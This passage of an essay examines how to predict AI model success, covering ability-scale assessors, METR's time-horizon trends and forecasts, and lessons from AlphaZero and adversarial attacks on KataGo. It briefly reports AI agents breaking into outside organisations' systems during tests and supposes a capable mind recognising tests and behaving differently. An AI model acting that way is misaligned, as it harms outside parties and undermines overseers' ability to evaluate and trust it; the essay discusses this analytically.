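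GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models may fit people's expectations better or worse. Those expectations probably come from experience of other people. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost always add up a restaurant bill, so seeing a person do the first is good evidence that they can do the second. Making the same inference about a language model is the kind of intuitive judgement that Kahneman and Klein would distrust, unless the user has had plenty of feedback on that model.

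### Predicting success from what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces the user's guess with a measurement. It describes 18 scales, each for one thing a question might require, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rates each question on every scale using written rubrics. *Scales++* (2025) uses such ratings to choose small but informative sets of test questions, with GPT-4o scoring each question from 0 to 5 on each scale.

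Comparing a model's results with these ratings gives a profile of its abilities. A second program, called an assessor, uses the ratings of a new question to estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly. Suppose a model usually succeeds up to level 4 in verbal comprehension but only up to level 2 in quantitative reasoning. A question about a contract might need level 4 verbal comprehension and level 1 quantitative reasoning, and a question about a loan might need the reverse. A user might find the two equally difficult, but the assessor would predict that the model will probably answer the contract question correctly and fail the loan question.

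This is the kind of formal reasoning that the argument from physics needed, because nobody has to imagine being the model. But the method can use only the differences that the scales describe, so the assessor has to give two questions with identical ratings the same forecast, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. The method could easily miss a weakness like KataGo's, because a scale based on what people find difficult would rate most ring positions as easy. Test questions also seldom come from an opponent looking for weaknesses.

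Such an assessor also predicts only whether a model will succeed at a task, not what else it will do while attempting it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, which neither company had intended.

### Forecasting a trend

Some researchers predict how capable the best models will be rather than how one model will do on one question. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a task, usually in software, by how long it takes a human expert. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original data, released in March 2025, the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

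METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added longer tasks and found faster growth in time horizons. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, and METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in that update, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, though a correction in March 2026 reduced METR's recent figures by up to a fifth.

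A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast. Starting from a horizon of five hours in late November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the end of 2026 is about 13 months away. The three rates then give:

| Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours |
| 131 days | about 40 hours |
| 89 days | about 108 hours |

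All three rates come from METR's own measurements, and the forecaster must decide which period is the better guide. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and can't keep doing so at the same rate once it makes up a large share of their computing budgets. If that is right, extending the fastest trend would overestimate growth, and a forecaster couldn't learn this from the trend alone.

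Forecasters have recently tended to guess too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote in early 2026 that forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The old seven-month doubling trend had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By May, METR had estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

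A panel of experts made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the test's hard problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After seeing newer results, the institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Some experts guessed higher than the median, and one test is a narrow basis for judging forecasters. Still, the panel follows the field professionally and was wrong about the near future, which should be easiest to forecast.

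### Averages and single tasks

A forecaster who got the trend exactly right would still know little about whether a model will complete a particular task. Suppose a model with a horizon of five hours attempts 200 unrelated five-hour tasks. It should complete about 100, and usually between 86 and 114. But a forecaster who knows only how long the tasks are can do no better than forecast 50 percent for each one. The average error under the squared penalty is then 0.25, the same as for forecasting a fair coin toss.

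Rating what each task demands could reduce this error. If half the tasks needed a skill that the model was poor at, it might complete 10 percent of those and 90 percent of the others. Its average would still be 50 percent, but a forecaster who knew which tasks needed the skill would have an average error of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Trends and task ratings are therefore useful for different decisions. An employer might need the trend to decide how many programmers to hire next year, but would need to know about the specific task to decide whether to let a model rewrite the payroll system.

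Even the average is uncertain. The upper limit of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. In the January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

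By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) describes a survey in which a panel was asked to forecast progress on this measure. If the best models stay above the range METR can reliably measure, it may be hard to tell which forecasts were right.

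### From narrow machines to broader minds

A machine that exceeds people in one domain can refute a claim about every greater mind, because one counterexample is enough. If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, then people can sometimes learn ideas from a player stronger than they are. KataGo's losses show that a program with a superhuman record can still lose to weaker opponents. Someone who believes in Vinge's strongly superhuman minds could fairly reply that AlphaZero is not one of them, since the grandmasters understood its plans once they had seen the moves. But in that case, superhuman results alone don't show that a mind is beyond human understanding.

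Arguing in the other direction, from a few game programs to minds in general, is much harder. Researchers knew AlphaZero's goal, could run it as often as they liked, and could read its concepts from its network without its cooperation. Pelrine's method depended on an attacker having played a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. A broader mind might notice that it kept losing in the same way and change how it played. It might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. But it could explain its ideas in words and answer questions, which AlphaZero could not do, so it might be a much better teacher if it wanted to be.

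Tseng and colleagues argue that if engineers can't remove a program's weaknesses in a game as simple and well defined as Go, they will probably find it even harder to do so for programs that act in the open-ended world. This seems right for engineers who use similar methods. The argument gives less reason to expect that people could find weaknesses in a mind far more capable than they are. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

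Language models are closer to a broad mind than game programs are, and the difficulty of measuring them may be the part of their record that best applies to such a mind. A chess program's rating can keep rising long after the program has passed every human, because it can play other programs and the rules decide who wins. METR's measure requires a person who can do the task, or at least an estimate of how long a person would take, so it doesn't work for tasks that no person could ever finish. Forecasters could still use tasks whose results people can check even if they can't produce them, such as machine-written proofs. But success at those might be weak evidence of how well a mind would govern a city or raise a child.
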